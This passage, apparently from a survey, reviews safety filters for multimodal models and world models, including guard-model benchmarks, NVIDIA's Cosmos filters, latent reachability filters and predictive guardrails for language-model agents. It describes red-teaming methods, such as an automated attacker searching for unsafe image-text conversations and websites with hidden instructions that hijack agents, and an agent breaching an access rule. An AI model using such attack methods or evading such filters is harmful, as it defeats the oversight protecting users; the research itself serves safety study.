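Each model gets a score for safety (detecting harmful content), utility (passing ordinary content) and reliability (avoiding unfounded alarms). The overall score is the cube root of their product. The general-purpose models MiMo-V2.5 (91.9) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (87.6) came first and second. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, so newer models may do better.

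The best dedicated filter, OmniGuard-7B, came third overall with a score of 86.0 because it rarely raised false alarms. Its safety score was only 67.1, and it caught 8% of the unsafe cases on SIUO, which tests for harm that arises when an image and text are combined. A developer who chose a filter by overall rank could easily miss these weaknesses.

Joint harm was difficult for all the models. On average, they caught 39% of the SIUO cases and 63% of the VLSBench cases, where the image is usually harmful by itself. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scored highest on both, with 73% and 100%. But Zhu and colleagues used VLSBench as a training source, and it has no harmless examples, so the perfect score could partly reflect familiarity with that kind of question.

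Familiarity may also explain why GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught every unsafe case in Video-SafetyBench, another of its training sources, but only 8% in Omni-SafetyBench's videos without text, which it hadn't trained on. The average across models was 42% on these videos and 89% on images without text from the same benchmark. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the filter averaged an F1 of 81.2 on video, but three of the five video test sets came from datasets that also supplied training examples.

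### False alarms from wording and blank pictures

Wang and colleagues tested whether wording alone could cause false alarms. They replaced the usual questions about ordinary pictures with phrases common in attacks on multimodal models, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The pictures and the new requests were harmless, separately and together.

A second test replaced the informative part of unsafe items with a placeholder of the same length. A picture became a white rectangle, a recording became silence, and text became a repeated mask word. If a filter still returns "unsafe", its verdict can't depend on the content that made the original unsafe.

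The table compares the share of items each filter flagged. The blanked items come from VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench, an older set of image-based attacks, so the first column of figures is an average across the two sets, weighted by size.

| Filter | Unsafe items | Same items, picture blanked | Harmless pictures, ordinary questions | Harmless pictures, suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 91% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
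| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 59% | 68% | 3% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 63% | 19% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned as a filter | 85% | 49% | 0% | 47% |
| MultiGuard | 83% | 79% | 0% | 84% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 0% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 46% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73% | 0% | 1% | 25% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged almost everything, so it would look excellent if tested only on unsafe items. The 7B version let through nearly all the ordinary questions, yet it flagged the unsafe items less often than the same items with the picture replaced by a blank one. Its verdicts on the unsafe items are therefore very weak evidence of whether it had detected the harm.

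Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B as a filter raised the share of unsafe items it caught by about 23 percentage points, but it also raised the share of blank pictures it flagged by 30 points. The gap between its flag rates on real and blank pictures, a rough measure of how much the picture contributes, fell from 44 points to 36. The fine-tuning data included 200 unsafe image-text items from MM-SafetyBench and 300 harmless items from the dataset that supplied the ordinary pictures. The filter may have learned to link each dataset's style of question to a verdict, which would explain why its false alarm rate on the ordinary pictures rose from 0% to 47% when only the wording changed.

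The meaning of an alarm on a blank picture depends on whether the filter also received the written request. The two source sets mostly put the harm in the picture, so "safe" should usually be the right answer for a blank one, with or without the request. If the request was included, its wording could have caused the alarm, but otherwise the filter would be raising an alarm with nothing in the input to justify it. MiniCPM-o-4.5 failed in a similar way on silent recordings, flagging none of them before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards.

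A filter can pass the blank test and still reach verdicts without good grounds. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B never flagged a blank picture, but it flagged 74% of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording. It apparently needs some visual content to flag a picture, but that content doesn't have to be dangerous. Blank pictures are also easy to recognise, so a filter could learn to let them through without getting better at judging real ones.

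### NVIDIA's filters for Cosmos

Cosmos is NVIDIA's family of world models, which developers use to generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. Its filter system is an attempt to apply text filtering to a world model, and it works in two stages, according to the *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* product page.

Before generation, it checks the written prompt:

1. A program reduces each word to its dictionary form and rejects the prompt if any word is on a list of banned terms.
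2. Aegis, a version of Llama Guard that NVIDIA fine-tuned on its own safety data, looks for harmful meaning that a word list would miss. It has no connection with the AEGIS filter for robot actions.
3. Another model rewrites the prompt to add detail and steer it away from objectionable content.

After generation, a classifier checks the video, and a face detector finds any face larger than 20 × 20 pixels so that the system can pixelate it.

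The prompt stage could reuse a text filter almost unchanged because the prompt is text. For the video stage, NVIDIA had to train a new classifier, using frames from real videos, frames from generated videos and human labels. An image encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a small network uses the vector to classify the frame as safe or unsafe. If the network classifies any frame as unsafe, the system blocks the whole video.

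Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA released on May 31, 2026, probably still has filters of this kind, but the evidence is indirect. The example requests for its video generator turn on a setting called "guardrails". The product page doesn't establish which filters the video generator uses, because it covers a Cosmos 3 model that answers in text. The page also seems to reuse older wording, since it refers to the NVIDIA Open Model License, whereas NVIDIA released Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1.

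Cosmos 3 also accepts starting images, short videos and sequences of actions, none of which a text filter can check. If a harmless prompt came with a harmful starting image, only an image filter or the check on the finished video could catch it. NVIDIA says it also removed invalid action sequences and unsafe control sequences from the training data, but that screening doesn't check what the finished model does with a new request.

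Users who download the model can run it without the filters. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has less control over downloaded copies, while on its own servers it can verify accounts, monitor use and send questionable outputs to human reviewers.

A more basic problem is that the filter's policy is about what people should see. Suppose a planner requests a video of what will happen if a robot arm swings left, and the predicted video shows the arm hitting someone. A filter might block the video as violent, even though the planner needs this prediction. The warning could be lost if the software treats the blocked video as missing data rather than as a reason to reject the plan.

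### The cost of filtering every frame

Blocking a video because of one frame makes small error rates add up. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and its errors are independent. The chance that it wrongly blocks a harmless clip of 240 frames, or ten seconds at 24 frames per second, is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^240 ≈ 21%

The chance is about 17% for the 189 frames that Cosmos 3 generates by default and about 33% for its maximum of 400 frames. To wrongly block only 1% of 240-frame clips, the classifier could misclassify at most about one harmless frame in 24,000.

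Errors on neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames look nearly the same. If a toy gun fools the classifier in one frame, it will probably fool it in the next one too. Correlation doesn't change the average number of wrongly flagged frames, which stays at 240 × 0.001 = 0.24 per clip, but it concentrates them in fewer clips. The chance of wrongly blocking a clip is therefore

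0.24 / (average number of flagged frames in a wrongly blocked clip)

As a simple illustration, we can divide the clip into equal blocks and assume the classifier either gets a whole block right or flags all of it, with independent errors between blocks.

| Length of each block | Harmless clips wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 frame (independent errors) | 21.3% |
| 6 frames (a quarter of a second) | 3.9% |
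| 24 frames (one second) | 1.0% |
| 240 frames (the whole clip) | 0.1% |

At this error rate, a filter's false alarm rate on whole clips could be anywhere in this range, so a developer needs to measure it directly. The average can also hide large differences between users. If the classifier mistakes kitchen knives for weapons, a company that trains cooking robots might have most of its videos blocked while other users notice nothing.

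Correlated errors also make harmful content easier to miss. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of unsafe frames, and a harmful scene lasts one second, or 24 frames. If the errors were independent, the classifier would almost never miss all 24. But if it makes the same mistake throughout the scene, it misses the whole scene 20% of the time, and checking more frames adds little protection.

A developer could require two flagged frames before blocking a clip. This would cut wrongful blocks from 21% to about 2.5% if the errors were independent, but would help much less if they came in long runs. It would also let through harm visible in only one frame. Zhu and colleagues point out that the order of steps in a tutorial may make it dangerous even when each step looks harmless, so a filter has to consider the sequence as well.

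### When there is no text or picture to check

All of these filters take words, pictures, video or sound as input. A latent world model may give the planner only a vector of numbers for each predicted state, which contains no words or pixels for a text or image filter to check.

Some world models have a decoder that turns the latent state into a picture, and a developer could run a filter on that picture. But decoding takes extra computation, and the picture may omit or misrepresent details that affect the planner's decision. This isn't possible with models that have no decoder, such as MuZero. The action sequences that Cosmos 3 can produce are also lists of numbers. For a single robot arm with a gripper, each step has ten values, and whether they are dangerous depends on what is in front of the arm.

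A classifier can work directly on a model's internal vectors. MultiGuard does this with a multimodal language model, though it also flagged 79% of the items with blank pictures. The developer of a world model would have to train a new classifier on latent states labeled by whether they lead to harm. The labels would also have to describe physical outcomes such as collisions, which the usual content categories don't cover.

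## Filters that predict the consequences of an action

A content filter can simply block a chatbot's reply, since this usually leaves the user no worse off than before. But a moving vehicle keeps moving when software blocks its next command, so it needs a different command while one can still help.

### Why blocking can come too late

Suppose a vehicle is 10 metres from an obstacle and can't steer around it. Its brakes slow it by at most 2 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v it needs at least v²/4 metres to stop. At 5 metres per second it needs 6.25 metres, so it can stop in time. At 7 metres per second it needs 12.25 metres, so it will hit the obstacle even at full braking. Nothing visible has gone wrong yet, and a photograph taken from the vehicle would look the same at both speeds.

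If a filter blocks the driving software's commands at the lower speed, and the vehicle rolls on at 5 metres per second, the vehicle uses up the spare 3.75 metres in 0.75 seconds. After that, no command can prevent the collision. Braking would still be better than doing nothing because it lowers the speed at impact. Full braking from 7 metres per second, for example, lowers it to 3 metres per second.

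Control engineers distinguish the failure set, the states in which the harm has happened, from the unsafe set, the states from which the system can no longer avoid it. Reachability analysis finds the unsafe set mathematically. The traditional version needs equations of motion and a definition of failure in terms of quantities like position and speed. These are available for braking, but there are no convenient equations for sweets sliding out of an open bag.

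### Building a latent safety filter

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a learned world model, which predicts the next latent state, f(z, a), from the current state z and an action a.

The second part is a failure classifier ℓ(z). People label recorded images as failures or not, and a small network learns to give safe states a positive score and failures a negative one. For a chosen margin δ, the loss is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe state and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure, so it reaches zero once every safe state scores at least δ and every failure scores at most −δ.

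The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To find the unsafe set, the method computes a value function V from the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a))}

The inner term is the value of the next state after the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the lowest score along the way. V(z) is therefore the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

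For the braking vehicle, ℓ is the distance to the obstacle, negative for positions beyond it. The score ℓ is 10 at both speeds, but V is 3.75 at 5 metres per second and −2.25 at 7. Because the equation takes a minimum instead of a sum, a hundred safe steps can't offset one collision, as they can under a limit on average cost.

In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V using rollouts in the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more failures to learn from them. The algorithm uses a discounted version,

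V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a))}

with γ below 1, which ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution. In one task, Nakamura and colleagues started each rollout from a real recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps, to keep it from drifting too far from the training data.

The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V. At run time, the filter checks each action a that a person or another policy proposes. If V(f(z, a)) is above a small margin ε, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. With a margin of half a metre, the vehicle at 5 metres per second could drive on until 6.75 metres remained, and then the filter would brake.

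### Skittles, blocks and a stiffer bag

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, because they could calculate the exact unsafe set for comparison. Using images and the car's heading, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a version given the car's true position and dynamics. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter's fallback policy avoided it 240 times, and the other version's policy avoided it 246 times.

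In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one failed attempt, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, after the blocks had fallen. The value function had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised safe completions from 64% to 80%.

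The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without spilling and 150 of spilling. To train a policy that would reliably fail, the researchers sealed the bag's opening and demonstrated lifting it from the closed end. With the bag open, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and four of 15 with it. In three of those four, only a single Skittle fell out. The filter didn't impair a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

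The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held different sweets. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, while the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. Such a filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures.

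A new safety rule normally requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) instead lets the user specify the rule with an image of the situation to avoid. For example, the user could give a table-sweeping robot an image of objects in an area that should stay clear. The filter scores each latent state by its similarity to the encoded image. During training, any image from the dataset can serve as the situation to avoid, so one filter learns to handle many possible rules.

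### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to this design is that the filter relies on the predictions it is supposed to guard against. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving into the region, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe spot elsewhere. A value function trained on such rollouts learns that driving into the region is safe. The fallback policy can then make matters worse by exploiting these errors, because it chooses the action with the highest predicted safety.

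Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state, and the filter measures how much they disagree, u. The safety score becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u)}

where κ is a positive constant and u_max is the most disagreement the filter tolerates. The score is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the networks disagree too much, so the fallback policy steers towards situations the model knows.

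Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

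The cruder measure also counts randomness that more data would not remove, so it makes the filter avoid situations the model understands well. Even UNISafe itself intervened 37.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the original filter. In tests with a real robot arm playing Jenga, which replayed 50 recorded attempts that had brought the tower down, UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the original filter.

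They set u_max so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar transitions will exceed it. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stayed below u_max until the car crashed. If the braking vehicle covered 1.5 times the expected distance at each step, it would need 9.4 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. A filter that waited until 6.75 metres remained would brake too late.

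Cao and Bansal's method, published in September 2026, measures the world model's errors as they happen. After each step it compares the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder computes from the new observation:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius q around the next predicted latent state. It then finds the lowest value among all latent states within that radius and uses it to decide whether to override the action. The radius grows with the errors, so the filter rarely intervenes while predictions are accurate and intervenes earlier as they get worse.

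The radius is a percentile of past errors, and the method adjusts the percentile after every step. The adjustable number α_t is roughly the share of errors that the filter lets fall outside the radius:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the values Cao and Bansal used, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the next radius, and each step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when about one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed maximum radius keeps the search out of latent states that correspond to no real situation.

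In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts, some successful and some not, to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both the new method and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, while the original filter prevented few. When the world model received out-of-date camera images, the best alternative rescued half as many failed attempts as the new method. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often left the robot stalled. The new method takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, which was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

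The method's mathematical guarantee covers how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often the robot fails. The robot also becomes more cautious only after an error is observed, so if the first error happens close to an obstacle, there may be no time to react. Some errors are never detected. If the hospital robot's encoder leaves the drip stand out of both the prediction and the new observation, the two will match and the radius will stay small.

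### The caution that a latent state forces on a filter

An encoder that drops a hazard also causes needless caution. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter can refuse an action in the dangerous situation only by refusing it in the safe one too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) quantifies this effect.

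Recorded actions were labelled safe or hazardous by their outcomes, and those with similar latent states and similar movements were grouped together. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a group with at least one hazardous action. Suppose one group has 40 safe actions and no hazardous ones, a second has 50 safe and one hazardous, and a third has 10 safe and 20 hazardous. The overlap is 60 out of 100, or 60%. To refuse every hazardous action, a filter that makes one decision per group must also refuse at least that share of the safe actions.

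In the experiment, a planner pushed a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with one block in a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. If the filter refused a push, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels, and set each filter's threshold so that it should accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

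| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Also use them to train the world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Train a separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The filter with a separate encoder cut these to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball so often.

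The planner's encoder received images of the block but discarded the information about it. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the separate encoder's filter classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. The planner used a joint-embedding world model, so the result illustrates the concern that such models may ignore details a guardrail needs.

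The column on block hazards may matter most for safety. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but most hazards came from the walls. A developer who checked only the overall rate wouldn't notice that one filter accepted 15% of block hazards.

The overlap figures depend on how finely the researchers group the data. For the separate encoder, the overlap was 52–54% with half as many latent groups and 37% with twice as many. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a group, which is how the first filter refused 30% of safe actions instead of 96%. The separate encoder had a different architecture from the other two, so its advantage may not come entirely from how it used the labels. The results also come from only one maze and one world model.

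### Recovery for language-model agents

Refusing can also do harm, for example when a language-model agent is steering a car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied the safety Bellman equation to agents that read and write text. They defined failure by outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. They then fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters, called ReGuard, to estimate the value of each action and choose a fallback. ReGuard learned from simulators, which show what each action leads to.

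In the driving task, the model reads a description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Acting alone, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a version of the guardrail with direct access to the simulator's state. ReGuard was overconfident in its fallback policy, correctly flagging only 56% of the actions from which that policy could not recover.

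Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that can only stop the agent. They trained a version of Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause a collision, and ended the run whenever it predicted one. This gave the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, and a real car can't stop instantly. The agent reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail.

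Adding a good recovery policy to this guardrail hardly helped. The policy completed 81.9% of runs safely when it drove the whole way, but the monitor predicted only one step ahead, so it often triggered the policy too late to avoid a collision. The braking vehicle would have the same problem at 7 metres per second. ReGuard learns its monitor and its fallback together, so the monitor's alarms depend on what the fallback can still achieve.

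The other two tasks give weaker support. In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to get a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training, while the small model ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. In the third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. The driver's rate of safe arrival rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. But ReGuard was given the steering direction, so this task tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

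Most office software has no simulator for predicting the eventual consequences of a click. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model as the world model for agents that operate a computer. In the paper's motivating example, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break later.

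SafePred handles each proposed action in three steps:

1. It gives the world model the current screen, the action, the task and a list of safety policies.
2. The world model describes the immediate change to the screen and the likely longer-term effect on the task, and names any policies the action would violate. It describes the longer-term effect directly, without simulating each step, to avoid compounding errors.
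3. A rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o as the agent. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the share of tasks that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where websites contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The guardrail's feedback also helped the agent complete more tasks, raising the completion rate from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP.

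These gains are weaker evidence for the value of long-term prediction than they seem. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, and HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that judges only the current step, already reached 92.9% compliance on them. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent complied 93.2% of the time, which left little room for improvement. SafePred and a general safety prompt both reached 100%, though the prompt lowered the agent's overall success rate on OS-Harm from 22% to 16%.

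### Where predictive guardrails failed

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this kind of guardrail more broadly. It looked for failures at three stages: how the prediction enters the decision, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether the agent uses it properly.

In the first stage, four agent models performed simulated office work and household tasks. They worked without predictions, with an optional prediction tool, or with a required check, modelled on SafePred, that could block an action. The table compares no prediction with the required check. The office scores run from 0 to 100.

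| Agent model | Safety, office | Completion, office | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The required check improved safety for all four models in the office tasks, but helped only Gemini in the household tasks. These results support the title's "not always" but not a stronger claim. With the check, the models used 6.3 times as many tokens per office task and 3.2 times as many per household task.

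The optional tool had little effect. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of office tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. In the office tasks, they usually changed their action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%.

Zhao and colleagues tested reliability by having seven models predict risks in recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead. Overall accuracy was often good even when a model missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when risks are rare, because a model that never warns is then right most of the time. Several models missed considerably more risks at later steps than at the first, which matters because catching later risks is the reason to use a predictive guardrail.

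For the third stage, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the required check. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen's office safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Gemini's safety score fell after the same change. Zhao and colleagues take the Qwen result as evidence that the safety gains don't depend on the prediction's content. But the altered feedback kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the check could still block the right actions. The result may show only that the explanation helped Qwen finish its work more than it helped it stay safe.

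Reversing the judgements made the check tend to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7, and Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing in an office breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion improved slightly. Qwen and GLM did no better than with ordinary predictions. A correct report on one action doesn't ensure that later actions will be safe, and some agents stopped checking because a forecast was favourable. In one case, an agent filed a compliance report after a forecast of zero risk, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

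In one household case, the guardrail identified the danger but eventually allowed the action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first, but the simulator had no way to do that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's second assessment also mentioned the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured. That assessment suggested managing the hazard through pouring technique and the placement of the mug, but the agent never received it. SafePred-style guardrails get their advice from a language model, which may suggest actions that are not possible, whereas a latent safety filter learns its fallback by trying actions in the world model.

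## Red-teaming when the output is not only text

Zhao and colleagues found weaknesses in predictive guardrails by running agents through fixed sets of tasks. A red team goes further and searches for the situations where a system is most likely to fail. This involves four choices: who or what searches, which inputs they search, what counts as a failure, and who or what judges whether one has happened.

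| System | Searcher | Inputs searched | Failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | A person or language model | Prompts | A reply that breaks a policy | A person or model that reads the reply |
| Image-text dialogue | A person or vision-language model | Prompts, pictures and their order | One or more replies that break a policy | A person or model that follows the whole conversation |
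| Video generator | A person or model | Prompts, starting images, actions | Objectionable content or false physics | A person or model that watches the whole video |
| Acting system | A person or scene-generating program | Instructions, scenes, timing, sensor faults | A harmful event, such as a collision | Sensors, a simulator or rules applied to the whole run |

Searching for failures is itself dangerous when the failures are physical. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that the usual red-teaming methods are hard to use safely on real robots. Testers therefore often use simulators, edited images or written questions instead. If the simulator is a learned world model, testers using it will miss any danger that the model fails to predict.

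The choice of judge also limits what a test can find. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues note that sensors can measure force and position but miss delayed damage, and that a simulator may omit the same things as the system it is testing. Human judges disagree, and judge models make errors.

### Conversations with images

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, automated the search for unsafe conversations using three models. An attacker, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received a harmful goal and chose the text and images for each turn. The target model replied, and an evaluator, GPT-4o, gave a risk score from 1 to 5:

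s_t = E(r_1, …, r_t)

Here r_1 to r_t are the target's replies so far, so the evaluator can detect harm that builds up over several turns. The attacker explored many continuations and spent more effort on those with high scores.

They ran this search against seven models, with one harmful goal for each of 60 types of risk.

| Target model | Goals for which the search found an unsafe conversation |
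|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.00% |
| LLaVA-OV-Chat-72B | 93.33% |
| InternVL3-78B | 95.00% |
| GPT-4o | 98.21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100.00% |

The search could try many conversations for each goal and needed only one to succeed, so these rates don't mean that most conversations with the models went wrong. Two of the rates can't come from exactly 60 goals. The nearest matches are 45 of 61 for Claude and 55 of 56 for GPT-4o, so the number of goals apparently varied a little. GPT-4o also judged its own replies, and all seven models are now old.

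To measure how much the images mattered, Huang and colleagues took 756 unsafe conversations from an earlier stage of the project, removed the images from each turn that had any, and had the target answer again. The number of turns scoring 4 or 5 fell from 652 to 411, and the average score fell by 0.375.

This probably overstates the effect of the images. The original conversations were in the set because they had turned out unsafe, so some replies would likely have scored lower on a second try even with the images. Some questions also referred to an image instead of naming the object, which makes them hard to answer without the image. Repeating the same turns with the images would show how much of the drop came from chance.

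Scores also rose over roughly the first six turns. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, because the evaluator considers all replies so far, so a harmful answer in turn two can still raise the score in turn five.

Existing filters missed many of these conversations. On a test set of 330, Llama Guard 4 flagged 8% of the unsafe user inputs and 17% of the unsafe replies. GPT-5-mini flagged 61% and 64%, and LLaVAShield, the filter that Huang and colleagues trained, flagged 92% and 88%. But LLaVAShield may have partly learned to recognise where a conversation came from, because it was trained on unsafe conversations from the same automated search, while the original safe ones came from a different dataset. On the separate VLGuard test, LLaVAShield caught more of the unsafe cases than GPT-5-mini, but only 84% of its alarms were correct, compared with 99% for GPT-5-mini.

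Developers' own summaries can be much less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the model card for a vision-language model that helps robots interpret scenes. According to the card, the model follows Google's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it builds on. The card gives no percentage and doesn't separate text inputs from images, so readers can learn little from this comparison about how well either model handles joint harm.

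### Generated video

NVIDIA red-teamed the original Cosmos models much as developers test a chatbot. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), a dedicated red team tested the models with ordinary and adversarial prompts from an internal collection. Specially trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 on several categories of harm, such as violence and harassment, and marked the frames where unsafe content began and ended. The team also tested each part of the filter system separately.

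Because the Cosmos video filter works frame by frame, marking the frames lets a developer check whether the filter reacted to the harmful scene or to something harmless elsewhere in the video. By publication, the team had tested more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos. NVIDIA doesn't report how many of the videos were unsafe or how many of those got past the filters, so this total doesn't show how well the system worked.

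The definition of failure covers only objectionable content, so a video in which a robot arm passes harmlessly through a person's hand might get the best possible score.

NVIDIA checked physical realism separately. In one check, annotators looked for physically impossible events, such as a person and a car merging, in 20 randomly chosen driving videos containing 157 tracked objects, and found none. If the objects were independent, this result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.9% per object. But objects in the same video aren't independent, and counting whole videos instead raises the upper limit to about 14% per video.

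Red-teaming also requires choosing scenes likely to cause failures, such as crowded junctions and pedestrians who disappear behind vans, rather than sampling at random. NVIDIA lists objects that fail to persist, inaccurate contact and violations of gravity among the limitations of its own models, so such failures evidently occur.

Outsiders know less about some other world-model developers. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that AMI Labs said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss product plans. Even Physicl, which supplies data to such companies, knew little about how they would use it. This secrecy makes outside red-teaming harder, because a tester who doesn't know whether a model will control a forklift or generate game levels can't tell which errors are dangerous. But it concerns products,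 so it isn't evidence that the companies neglect safety testing.

### Robot safety judgements

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models agree with people about what a robot should do. They generated its main set of images and instructions in five steps:

1. Take an ordinary frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. Have a vision-language model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
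3. Have an image generator make the change.
4. Have the vision-language model write several contexts for the picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
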